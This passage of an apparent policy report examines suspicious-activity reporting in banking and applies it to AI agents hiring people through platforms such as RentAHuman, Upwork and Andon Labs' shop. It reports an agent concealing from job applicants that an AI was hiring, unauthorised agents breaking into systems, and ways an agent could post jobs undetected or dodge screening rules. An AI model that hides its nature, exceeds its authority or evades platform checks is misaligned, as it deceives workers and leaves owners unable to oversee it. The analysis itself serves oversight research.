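The Justice Department surveyed its agencies on what they could record and included more statistics in its second report, and GAO considers its 2022 recommendations met. But GAO found in 2024 that the government still had no complete data on the outcomes of money-laundering investigations. The department planned to build a shared database through its organised crime and drug task forces, but it closed the task forces in 2025, and GAO's recommendation remains open.

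A new reporting system for AI-directed tasks could avoid some of this trouble by requiring investigators from the first day to record which reports they used and for what. Adding such records after millions of reports had accumulated would be much harder.

FinCEN can trace results more easily in its Rapid Response Program, which tries to recover money stolen through online fraud. In fiscal 2025 the program handled 392 referrals, with reported losses of $362.6 million. Foreign and other partners froze $182.2 million of that money and returned $95.5 million to victims. In these cases someone already knows that a crime has happened and where the money went, and FinCEN acts at once. In AI terms, such a referral is closer to an incident report than to a report on a suspicious client.

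### How both sides can be right

The dispute is partly about whether to measure the share of cases that have reports or the share of reports that are linked to cases. Four out of five new IRS cases, roughly 2,225, had a suspicious activity report on the main suspect. Even if each of those cases had ten such reports, the total of 22,250 would be less than 0.5% of one year's filings. The database can therefore be useful to nearly every investigator even though very few of its reports are used.

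FinCEN can therefore defend the reports as a reference source for investigators, though critics can fairly say that they rarely provide the first sign of a crime. Guy Ficco, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, calls the data "often the first signal that something isn't right". Judging by the 11.7% figure, this appears to be true of a minority of cases.

Anthony argues that this distinction undermines the legal case for reporting. If the reports mostly help after the police suspect somebody, the police could get a warrant for that person's bank records, and banks wouldn't need to report millions of other customers. The main difficulty with this argument is that an investigator has to know which bank to ask. A report identifies the bank, and it may describe transactions that the investigator had no reason to look for.

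Investigators in the United States have another way to find the right bank. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, if they have credible evidence linking a person or company to terrorism or money laundering, they can ask financial firms, through FinCEN, whether they have accounts or transactions for that person or company. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 requests covering 6,883 people and companies, and firms reported 64,259 matches. This gives some support to Anthony's view that investigators could begin with a suspect, but it would not help with cases that nobody would have noticed without a report.

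Neither side counts deterrence. Some criminals may keep their money out of banks because they expect a report, and may pay more or take greater risks to move it another way. Arrest figures cannot include crimes that people decided not to commit. But deterrence is a convenient argument for defenders of the system, since it could justify any number of reports. The official data contain no estimate of its size.

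Thousands of financial investigators use the reports to look up people they already suspect, but this benefit may not carry over to AI-directed tasks. If few people were investigating unauthorised agents, few would search a database of reports about them. Its value would then depend mainly on alerting people to new cases, which banking reports seldom do. The deterrent effect would also be uncertain, because an agent can't go to prison, although the prospect of reports might make its operator supervise it more carefully.

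### What compliance costs

Estimates of the cost to banks range from millions to tens of billions of dollars, mainly because they cover different work. At the low end, FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024) estimates that each suspicious activity report takes 1.98 hours. With 4.37 million reports and labour at $37.79 an hour, that comes to 8.6 million hours and $327 million a year, or about $75 per report.

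This estimate includes time spent reviewing alerts that staff have passed on for closer review, even if the bank decides not to file. But when FinCEN developed the method in 2020, it acknowledged that it had no data on the cost of some other steps. The estimate also uses an hourly rate from 2019.

Anthony cites a much higher figure, $59 billion a year, from a 2023 study by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. That figure covers all financial crime compliance costs, so dividing it by the number of suspicious activity reports would greatly exaggerate the cost of each report.

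GAO's figures are narrower but easier to interpret. GAO examined 11 banks and estimated that each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* reports that, on average, 28% of these costs went on reporting and 29% on checks on customers, with much of the rest going on training, testing and software. Eleven banks are too few for a national total, but their costs suggest that FinCEN's estimate leaves out most of what banks spend on compliance.

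The burden was about 2% of operating expenses for small banks and less than 1% for larger ones. Small freelance platforms could face the same problem, and their transactions are worth far less. At FinCEN's low estimate of $75, a report on a typical $25 RentAHuman job would cost three times as much as the job.

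## Why do banks file so many reports, and what reduces the number?

A bank risks much more by not filing a report than by filing one, so an analyst who is unsure will tend to file. Regulators use the term "defensive filing" for reporting a doubtful case mainly to avoid a penalty for not reporting it. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks increasingly saw filing more reports, even when nothing was suspicious, as "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny".

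Defensive filing wastes the bank's time, and Takáts (2006) argues in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that it also makes the good reports less useful. Takáts quotes FinCEN's warning and explains the problem with a formal model. The paper's main conclusion is that higher fines on banks can lead the government to catch fewer launderers.

### The model

The model has a government, a bank and one money transfer, which is either laundering or legitimate. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer. If it does, it receives a signal that is either high (the transfer looks like laundering) or low (it looks normal), and that is sometimes wrong. The bank then reports the transfer or stays silent, but it cannot convey how suspicious the transfer is. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank did not report,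 but never for reporting an innocent customer.

Let *a* be the probability that a transfer is laundering before anyone has looked at it. Let *d* be the accuracy of the signal, meaning the chance that it is high for a laundering transfer and, equally, the chance that it is low for a legitimate one. A high signal can arise in two ways. Either the transfer is laundering and the signal is right, with probability *ad*, or the transfer is legitimate and the signal is wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *a* − *d* + 2*ad*. The chance that a transfer with a high signal really is laundering is the first probability divided by this total:

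*ad* / (1 − *a* − *d* + 2*ad*)

If *a* = 1% and *d* = 90%, then among 100,000 transfers, 1,000 are laundering. The signal is high for 900 of these and for 9,900 of the 99,000 legitimate transfers, so 900 of the 10,800 high signals, or about 8.3%, are laundering. If the bank reports only these 10,800, a reported transfer is about eight times as likely as the average transfer to be laundering. If the bank reports all 100,000, only 1% of its reports concern laundering, and the government learns nothing from them about which transfers are more suspicious.

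The cost of investigating rises with the square of the effort, so the government should match its effort to the chance of laundering. By Takáts's formulas, if it investigates each reported transfer hard enough to have a 50% chance of learning the truth, it should investigate each unreported transfer only hard enough for a 0.7% chance. If the bank reports everything, the government should investigate each transfer hard enough for a 6% chance.

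| What the bank does | Reports per 100,000 transfers | Share of reports that concern laundering | Share of laundering that the government catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and reports only high signals | 10,800 | 8.3% | 45% |
| Monitors and reports everything | 100,000 | 1% | 6% |
| Neither monitors nor reports | 0 | No reports | 6% |

Reporting everything helps the government no more than reporting nothing, and it costs the bank more. The share caught drops from 45% to 6% partly because weak leads give the government less reason to spend money. But even if the government's total spending stayed the same, it would catch only about 16%.

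### Fines, fees and harm

A fine can be too low to make a bank monitor transfers, or so high that the bank reports everything. A bank with a low signal knows there is a 0.11% chance that the transfer is laundering, and a 0.7% chance that the government would find out if it is. Not reporting therefore leads to a fine about once in 130,000 cases. If a report costs $75, as FinCEN estimates, the bank will prefer to report everything once the fine exceeds about $10 million. If monitoring costs $1 per transfer, the fine must be at least about $150,000 to make monitoring worthwhile for the bank. These amounts are only illustrative.

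Takáts's first remedy is therefore to keep fines moderate, because an excessive fine distorts the information a bank provides. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 for the heaviest possible penalties to deter crime, but Takáts replies that a bank is usually an honest informant, not a criminal. Supervisors could also promise a period without fines to banks with a good reporting record.

The second remedy is a fee for each report. Every weak report makes the others slightly less informative, and a fee charges the bank for that damage. Fees become necessary when monitoring is expensive compared with reporting, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. In the example, moderate fines work without a fee as long as monitoring a transfer costs less than about eight times as much as a report. If the signal were right only 60% of the time, monitoring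 would have to cost less than half as much as a report. The government could return the fees to the industry, since they are meant to change behaviour, not raise money.

The least intuitive result is that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Suppose the harm rises by 50% because more of the money now pays for terrorism. The government then has good reason to investigate harder, including transfers that no bank reported. This makes it 50% more likely to discover a case the bank missed, which raises the bank's incentive to report by the same proportion. To keep that incentive unchanged, the government has to cut the fine by a third. In the example, the upper limit on the fine falls from about $10 million to $6.6 million. A fine of $8 million would have worked well before, but would now push the bank into reporting everything. Takáts concludes that the higher fines in the USA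 PATRIOT Act of 2001 were an understandable mistake.

Lawmakers would probably feel the same urge to raise fines on platforms after a serious incident involving an unauthorised agent. But the argument for lower fines holds only if someone is looking for unreported cases. If no public body did this for AI-directed tasks, a platform would have little reason to monitor them, however large the fine.

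### Where banking differs from the model

In practice, a report conveys more than a yes or no. American banks write a narrative, and Italian banks grade the risk of each report on a scale from 1 to 5. Takáts replies that a short report still can't hold everything the bank knows about its customer. That is fair, but graded reports would let the government review the weakest ones last.

The assumption about fines is also only partly true, since American regulators penalise inadequate programmes rather than single misses. Takáts acknowledges this, but argues that regulators in effect judge a programme by whether it caught the transactions that look suspicious in hindsight. Under the examiners' manual, they should not do this, but a bank's lawyers may not want to rely on that. The other half of the assumption, that banks face no fine for reporting innocent customers, is more accurate.

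A larger problem is that, in the model, the government uses each report only once, to choose whom to investigate. In practice, most use of the database consists of searches for known suspects, which weak reports do little to hinder. Reports can also be useful in bulk. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes how FinCEN analysed 33,904 reports and linked about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity to online investment scams. Excessive reporting therefore does more damage to reports as alerts than as a reference source. The model may fit a database of unauthorised agents better than it fits banking, because such a database would depend mainly on alerts.

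Takáts also treats the amount of laundering as fixed. If more reporting deters some launderers, extra reports have a benefit the model leaves out.

Takáts's evidence comes from the United States around 2001. The yearly number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level. These trends fit the model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that prosecutors had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

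### Two studies of Italian banks

Italy provides more detailed evidence, but the two main studies reach different conclusions. In 2009, to reduce the number of useless reports, the country moved from fixed reporting criteria to a "risk-based" system, in which banks judge what is suspicious. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the change had that effect, using yearly data on 103 provinces from 2009 to 2012.

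Their theory also accounts for deterrence. A bank that reports on slight evidence catches more launderers, and so discourages laundering, but it also reports more innocent people. The standard of evidence that deters the most laundering usually differs from the one that produces the fewest errors.

Nobody can directly observe how much evidence banks require before filing a report, so dalla Pellegrina and colleagues estimated it by comparing the number of reports in each province with the number of crimes that produce money to launder, such as drug trafficking and fraud. On this measure, banks required less evidence every year. Reports also grew faster than banking business. Italy's financial intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008 and 20.7% in 2009. The study concludes that Italian banks were probably filing too many reports, though with some benefit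 for deterrence.

The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The study calculates banks' standard of evidence from the number of reports, so a rise in reports lowers it almost by definition. The dismissal rate fell to 13.1% in 2010 and 4% in 2011, which dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute to a new computer system at the intelligence unit. The rise in reports lasted about two years, so it could also reflect banks learning new rules. According to the text, laundering decreases when banks demand more evidence, but the printed regression results show the opposite. This discrepancy matters because the study uses the direction of the relationship to judge whether banks' standards were too low or too high. The study had no data on missed cases, so its claim that banks missed fewer launderers comes from the theory.

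In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) studied what banks do after an inspection. They followed 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which were inspected during that time. They compared each inspected bank before and after the visit with similar banks that weren't inspected, to separate the effect of the inspection from general trends.

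Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports, and the additional reports were about as good as the earlier ones. The intelligence unit rates the risk of every report itself. Its low-risk and high-risk categories grew by similar amounts, and the share of high-risk reports did not change significantly. This is evidence against defensive filing, which should have added mostly poor reports. Nearly all the increase came from inspections that led to formal action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

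The banks' own ratings were less reliable. After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk and only 7% more that they rated low-risk, but the intelligence unit's ratings did not show the same shift. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions, or wanted to look diligent. These ratings would be less useful to the government if banks inflated them under pressure.

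Regulators do not choose banks for inspection at random, and the study can correct only for differences it measures. A risk rating also does not mean that anyone was convicted. A later version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), adds data on what investigators did with the reports and finds that reports useful to them also increased.

Gara and colleagues have the stronger design, because they compare banks under the same rules and use quality ratings that someone other than the bank assigned. Their result does not refute Takáts, who also expects pressure to improve reporting until it becomes excessive, and a letter of reprimand in Italy is far milder than the fines American banks fear. But their result shows that a rise in reports after enforcement is not, by itself, a sign of defensive filing.

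### Fewer reports in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, by contrast, the number of reports fell, at least for a while. In 2005 the Dutch gave banks more room for judgment, as Italy did later, and raised one of the fixed thresholds for banks from €10,000 to €15,000. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports fell by half, from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. In the United States, reports from banks and similar institutions nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007.

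The Dutch figures leave out money-transfer firms, which filed 88% of all reports in 2007. With these firms included, the total rose to 214,040 that year because Western Union and MoneyGram had become subject to the reporting duty. Excluding them makes sense when judging how existing firms responded to the new rules, but the intelligence unit still had to deal with their reports.

Unger and van Waarden also conclude that quality improved. In 2007 the Dutch intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports to be truly suspicious, compared with 22% of those from money-transfer firms. Convictions for laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. However, there is no earlier figure to compare with the 48%, and laundering had been a separate crime in Dutch law only since 2001, so convictions might have risen anyway as prosecutors got used to the law. The intelligence unit could also check reports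 against police, tax and social security records, which helped it pick out the good ones. Unger and van Waarden point out that citizens lose some privacy under this approach.

They attribute the low numbers to Dutch firms having little to fear. The maximum fine for not reporting was €150,000, and most offenders paid between €175 and €11,250. Officials had also written the new criteria with the trade associations of banks and other industries. American firms faced multimillion-dollar fines and a more aggressive legal culture, so they filed reports to be safe. This supports Takáts's case for moderate fines, but a comparison of two countries can't separate the effect of fines from the effects of other differences between them. Unger and van Waarden also doubt that the United States could adopt Dutch penalties without changing much else in its legal system.

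They also suggest that a bank could deliberately over-report to protect valuable customers, whose names would then be hard for the government to find among thousands of others. They give no example of a bank doing this.

Dutch banks' restraint in reporting did not last. DNB, the Dutch central bank, has since noted that banks' reports of unusual transactions have "risen sharply" and that their policies on accepting customers and closing accounts have become stricter. DNB now argues for a more risk-based approach, which the 2005 reform was meant to introduce.

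### What American regulators have tried

American regulators have recently tried to reduce defensive filing by telling banks what they need not do. Three answers in the October 2025 guidance concern deposits just under the cash-report limit, records of decisions not to file, and customers the bank has already reported. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing activity by such customers at least every 90 days, and over time many banks came to treat this as a duty to review the customer again after each report. Under the new guidance, no separate review is necessary if the bank's ordinary monitoring would pick up further suspicious activity.

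When FinCEN (2025) announced the guidance, it quoted John Hurley, a senior Treasury official, who said that reports should help law enforcement and not end up "overwhelming the system with noise". But the guidance does not change any law or penalty, so it can reduce filing only if banks had been doing more than the rules required and now feel safe enough to stop. Most filings are original reports, so even a large drop in continuing reports would not change the total much.

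In April 2026 FinCEN and three banking regulators went further, proposing that banks direct their effort to higher-risk customers and activities. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. Under the Federal Reserve's version, as Morrison Foerster describes it, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. A bank would therefore be judged on whether its programme worked, and would have less to fear from missing one customer. These rules were still proposals in late October 2026.

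In Takáts's terms, this would lower the expected fine for an isolated miss while keeping large fines for serious misconduct. FinCEN still imposes large fines. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, in its second action against the firm and its largest penalty on a broker-dealer.

Similar advice in the existing manual has not ended defensive filing, so banks may still doubt that examiners will overlook a single failure. The proposals would probably have more effect if regulators also told banks which reports had been useless, because few banks find out.

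One recent change to a threshold will increase the number of reports. FinCEN requires money services businesses along parts of the border with Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000. In September 2026, it renewed this order until 1 March 2027, but removed the counties in California and Arizona and limited the order in Texas and New Mexico to certain postcodes.

### When AI writes the reports

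Takáts predicted in 2006 that technology would make reports cheaper and so encourage banks to file too many. Large language models can now draft the narrative, which is the slowest part of the form to write. If they cut the cost of a report from $75 to $15, the highest fine the bank in the example above could face before it starts reporting everything falls from about $10 million to $2 million. A bank that had been selective under an $8 million fine would then report everything, even though the rules had not changed.

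According to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity reports*, officials from AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence unit and regulator, met several banks to urge more care with AI, and reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private. Katie Miller, AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, said the agency did not want large numbers of "low-quality" reports full of data but with little intelligence value, because with more data "there's a problem of noise". She also said that banks were leaning towards fewer and better reports, and that AUSTRAC would need to assess any use of AI just to increase the volume. AUSTRAC's warning is about a possible problem, and it includes no count of AI-written reports.

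Avalon Ingram, an executive at the payments network SWIFT, was more positive, telling a conference that regulators had praised reports written with language models because they contained more information. *Regulators say SARs reports written with LLMs are 'more accurate'* (O'Donoghue, 2025) relays this remark but quotes no regulator saying so. Ingram and Miller may both be right, since a well-written report can still concern an innocent customer. A report can also add detail without adding insight, which was part of Miller's complaint.

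AI could also help banks decide whom to report, and the model's results are more encouraging here. If better software raised the signal's accuracy from 90% to 95%, the share of high signals that come from laundering would rise from 8.3% to about 16%. The bank could also be more confident that customers with low signals were innocent, so the fine needed to make it report everyone would rise from about $10 million to $44 million. Regulators therefore have reason to welcome AI that improves detection, but to be wary of AI that only lowers the cost of writing reports.

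Some firms can file too many reports while others file too few. AUSTRAC found that 98% of Australian wealth management businesses filed no reports in 2025, and that three businesses filed nearly two thirds of the industry's total. Asking all firms to file fewer reports could give those that file none an excuse to continue, and raising fines across the board could make the busiest filers report even more.

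Freelance platforms could face this problem from the start. A platform that already screens listings with software could have the same software write and send a report on every listing it flags, at almost no cost. Even a small fine for missed cases might then lead the platform to report nearly everything. A fee of a few dollars per report would give it a reason to be selective, but on a $25 job the fee could be more than the platform earns.

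## Are AI systems already hiring people, and can anyone tell?

AI agents have hired people, but in the confirmed cases their owners wanted them to. Nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of an unauthorised agent hiring anyone. That is weak reassurance, because workers and platforms usually cannot see who or what decided to post a job.

### The RentAHuman study

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could search for workers, post jobs and pay for them. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings then public, which clients had posted over about two weeks. Two coders separately judged whether each listing was relevant to security and sorted the relevant ones by type of abuse. They discussed their disagreements and counted a listing as harmless if they still couldn't agree.

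The site's server records how each listing arrives. Clients posted 204 of the 303 listings through the ordinary website. The other 99, about a third, came through channels meant for software. Of these, 52 used an API, which lets any program send instructions to the site, and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The 99 listings came from 28 account IDs, and the five busiest posted 49 of them.

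Workers could not learn any of this from the site's client-type label, which read "human" on 300 of the 303 listings. Mehta and Deshkumar say these included all 99 listings from the software channels, but they also describe one account on those channels, OmegaAI Bot, as labeled "other". The label seems to default to "human".

Mehta and Deshkumar call 99 a lower bound because a bot that operates a web browser looks like a person to the site. It is a lower bound for listings posted by software, but not for listings posted by AI agents, because a person can write a short script that sends jobs through the API or tell a chatbot exactly what to post. The number of AI-directed tasks could therefore have been higher or lower than 99.

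The software channels supplied about 39% of listings in the first five days and 24% after that, which looks more like people trying out a new site than steady demand from agents.

Counting listings also overstates how much hiring took place. The 303 listings had places for 12,049 workers, but by the study's figures clients filled at most about 2.5% of those places. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 had no worker on record. One researcher applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Some clients may get work done for free this way, since applicants do the task in the hope of being chosen.

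### Three signs of automation

Because people can use the software channels too, Mehta and Deshkumar looked for patterns that would be hard to produce by hand.

One pattern was bursts of posts through the software channels. These channels carried half as many listings as the website, so at an even pace the gaps between listings would have been twice as long as the website's. Instead, the median gap was four minutes, compared with about 34 minutes on the website. The busiest account, which used the display names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. A program almost certainly submitted them, but a person could have written all 20 jobs in a spreadsheet first and had the program upload them.

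The listings also included 55 groups with nearly identical titles. One account kept posting similar software jobs, and another kept asking for photographs. This repetition suggests that each group had a single source. It is weaker evidence of automation than the timing, because people copy and paste job adverts, and a language model can easily word every listing differently.

The most informative sign was where the results went. An operation called GroundAssist paid workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address read by a program. Software seems to have managed the whole job, with nobody reading the answers. Some of the addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign that the receiving program ran on the same machine as the posting agent. It also suggests that nobody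 checked the listing before it went up, because a worker who used that address would have sent the answer to their own computer.

These patterns are good evidence that software posted many of the 99 listings, but much weaker evidence of who decided that the work should be done. A mapping company that wanted to check the opening hours of 500 libraries could write a simple program to post the jobs and collect the answers. Its listings would show all three signs, even though no AI was involved and the company had approved everything.

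An unauthorised agent, however, might show none of these signs. In the example of the photographer at the loading bay, the agent needs only one listing, so there is no burst of listings and no repeated title. If it posts through a browser and receives the pictures through the site's own messages, it looks like an ordinary client to the platform.

### What the coders found

The coders sorted the abusive listings into six classes. Many of the jobs were cheap and offered places to a large number of workers.

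| Type of abuse | Listings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening new email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews and daily meetings as somebody else |
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | Photographing a glacier, with location data attached |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 workers |
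| Getting round login codes | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through the client's link |

Reconnaissance is the class closest to the loading bay, and its 12 listings vary a great deal. Seven were the calls to the library, which sound harmless. Another client wanted a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face, which could be very dangerous for that person. In-person work was fairly unusual on the site, since more than nine in ten listings allowed remote work.

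The study reports strong agreement between the coders on which listings were relevant to security, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But it also reports that they disagreed on 24 listings. If about 51 of the 303 listings were relevant, as its later figures imply, 24 disagreements give a kappa of only about 0.72. This is still reasonable agreement, but a fair number of the labels depended on discussion.

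Abuse on a freelance site is not a sign that an AI is hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from the early 2010s which found that around 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs. People were buying these services from each other long before AI agents could. The two RentAHuman frauds that their study describes in most detail also came through the ordinary website. One was a request for new email accounts, and the other was a request for a stand-in at job interviews.

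### Seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar then tested whether simple software could have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules, most of which search a listing for telltale words. The rules cover:

- requests to create accounts
- shared passwords
- contact or payment outside the site
- one-time login codes
- secrecy or impersonation
- many places at low pay
- paid following on social media

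Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings. By the study's count, 51 of these were abusive and one was innocent. The rules also caught every listing the coders had marked as relevant to security.

The rules would probably do much worse on new listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after finishing the labels, which they present as a safeguard against circular reasoning. This order does stop the rules from influencing most of the labels. But it also means they knew which listings the rules had to catch, and they tested the rules on those same listings. A fairer test would have used listings posted in March.

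The labels were not entirely independent of the rules, either. After the rules flagged two listings that one coder had considered borderline, the coders reviewed them again and counted them as abusive. The study also does not count obvious spam and test posts as false positives. A platform might be glad to remove those posts, but reports about them would waste an investigator's time.

A bigger problem is that the six classes add up to only 35 listings, while the rules are credited with catching 51, so at least 16 listings count as abuse without belonging to any class the study describes. Many of them probably come from the rule on low pay and many places, which is credited with 34 abusive listings. That rule could have caught at most 30 of the 35, because the four impersonation jobs and the one about login codes had a single place each. If all 16 unexplained listings were innocent, the rules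 would have produced 17 false positives in 52 flags, or about one in three. A false positive rate that high matters even more when the abuse being screened for is rare.

Mehta and Deshkumar describe the rules as a minimum and note that a client could get round them by rewording a request or splitting a large job into several small ones. None of the seven rules covers photographs of buildings or visits to a named person, so the rules would probably have missed the loading bay case, and it is hard to see how they caught all 12 reconnaissance listings.

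The rules are still a sensible way to catch crude fraud on a site that seemed to have no moderation. But they apply equally to people and agents, and none tests whether an agent had permission to post.

### Staged hires

Journalists who looked into RentAHuman in its first weeks found few agents doing real hiring. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for $20 an hour and then for $5, and received no messages. According to Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, Rogers then applied for jobs, and one client accepted him almost at once to deliver flowers to Anthropic, the AI company, for $110. The job turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI startup. When he didn't reply, an agent sent him ten messages in less than a day asking whether he had delivered the flowers, and then began writing to his work email. The agent may well have run the job by itself, but people had planned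 the campaign.

Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises a more extensive investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, though Artificial Studio sells AI tools and uses the story to advertise them. The researcher Christopher Helm had found that anyone could read the site's internal data without a password. Of the 500,000 profiles he downloaded in February, more than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings.

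Die Zeit also spoke to three people who had said publicly that a bot called Memeothy hired them. All three admitted they had contacted the bot first, and they had dealt with it through private messages on X, not RentAHuman. When the newspaper wrote to the bot, the replies took more than a week, which suggested that a person was writing them.

Artificial Studio concludes that no one completed any jobs through the site. Helm's data may not fully support that, because clients can either book a worker directly or post a listing for workers to apply to, and a column of bookings might cover only direct bookings. Mehta and Deshkumar found 39 listings marked "assigned" in the same month. Still, both sets of data suggest very little work was getting done.

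At least one later job went ahead. In March, an agent named Lobsty Klawfman hired a man in Mexico for $270 to buy a lobster and release it into the sea. For *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a…*, Wilkins interviewed the agent's anonymous operators by email. They said that the agent had thought of the idea and picked the worker from about 70 candidates, and that they had stepped in only a few times. But the agent could not view photos or videos, so they had to tell it that the worker's video had missed the moment of release. The agent then publicly scolded him. The worker complained that he was never paid, but the operators said they had sent the money.

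Even if the agent did think of the lobster, it had its operators' permission. They knew about the plan, supplied the facts and let it spend the money. A worker who sees only the listing can't tell whether an agent that takes the initiative is also exceeding its authority.

Artificial Studio also argues that the whole site was a scheme to sell a valuable web address. One founder did boast in February about "the most profitable domain trade of the decade". But Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* lists the business among the startups it backs, and the site was still running in December 2026. By then RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* claimed more than 787,000 profiles, though that count is weak evidence of hiring because so many of the early profiles were duplicates. The page still advertises hiring by AI agents, but it also offers services that human clients might want, such as holding signs on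 busy corners and comparing designs.

### Agents that hired for their owners

There is better evidence of AI agents hiring people outside RentAHuman. In *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, an interview with Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), Hayden Brown said that agents try to open accounts and post jobs on Upwork, the freelance marketplace she runs, when clients ask them for things they can't do alone. She called it "a small volume" and said the agents were "not very good at it" because they didn't understand the work well enough to explain it.

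Brown gave no numbers and did not say how Upwork recognises these agents. Upwork may notice mainly the clumsy ones, because an agent that wrote a clear advert and used its owner's existing account would be much harder to spot. The company could therefore be undercounting the agents that succeed. Brown also has a commercial reason to talk about agents that need human help, since Upwork is about to sell the services of freelancers and AI agents working in pairs. Her account still matters because it describes agents using a platform that was not built for them.

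The clearest case of an AI agent hiring people is at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents fail, leased the shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. Luna offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Andon Labs' founders told Good Morning America that they watched the hiring without intervening, even when Luna rejected people they would have chosen.

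Luna hired two full-time workers at the shop. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company has since done something similar at a café, where Fortune (2026) reports that an agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, held phone interviews and made offers.

Luna's adverts did not mention that an AI ran the shop. Luna explained that saying so "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". It told applicants who asked directly, but did not always tell the others. Andon Labs was open about the experiment, but someone who saw only the advert on Indeed would have had no reason to suspect that an AI was hiring. Because Luna hired through an ordinary website, a study that looked for special software channels would have missed it.

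In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after the lab asked it to find its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Luna has also made many mistakes. When it needed a painter for the shopfront, it tried to hire one in Afghanistan. This was a bad choice, but choosing a painter was part of its job. To the painter, a foolish request from an authorised agent could look exactly like a request from an unauthorised one.

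### Agents that hired without permission

There appear to be no confirmed cases of an unauthorised agent hiring somebody. The closest candidates are a few RentAHuman listings, each with a more ordinary explanation.

The account that seemed to belong to a coding assistant posted seven jobs under the names "Cursor Agent" and "User", with a median gap of 84 seconds between posts. The assistant, part of a coding tool called Cursor, may have sought help without telling the programmer using it, but the programmer may equally have asked it to find freelancers.

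Another account, Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, including the positions of screws and cameras. The listing read, "I need a body." A person could have written this to sound like an agent pursuing its own plans, and many people had reason to on a site full of jokes and publicity stunts. Mehta and Deshkumar think the level of detail and the speed of posting point to an AI author. Even if they are right, the AI's owner may have suggested the project. The owner of the agent that ordered the cold Pepsi in Barcelona was due to receive it himself, so he would have found out at 19:30.

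Computer break-ins remain the clearest cases of agents exceeding their authority. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) covers some by OpenAI and Anthropic models, but an agent can break into a system without hiring anyone. If Brown is right that agents are still bad at explaining work to people, hiring may also be a poor option for them. Both points suggest that the true number of cases of agents hiring people is small, at least for now.

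But the number of unauthorised jobs could also be greater than zero without anyone knowing. A break-in may leave traces in the victim's systems and the developer's logs, and somebody has a strong reason to look for them. An unauthorised job for $25 would leave a listing labelled "human", a worker who did as the client asked, and a small charge on the owner's card. An owner who noticed the charge might assume that a thief had used the card, and the bank would probably record it as ordinary card fraud.

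## What would make an AI-directed task suspicious?

An unauthorised job can look like any other job, so a reporting rule would have to be based on something a platform or worker can see. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) describes suspicion in financial law as a threshold below proof but above intuition. Four facts about a task might be enough to meet that threshold.

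### Four possible triggers

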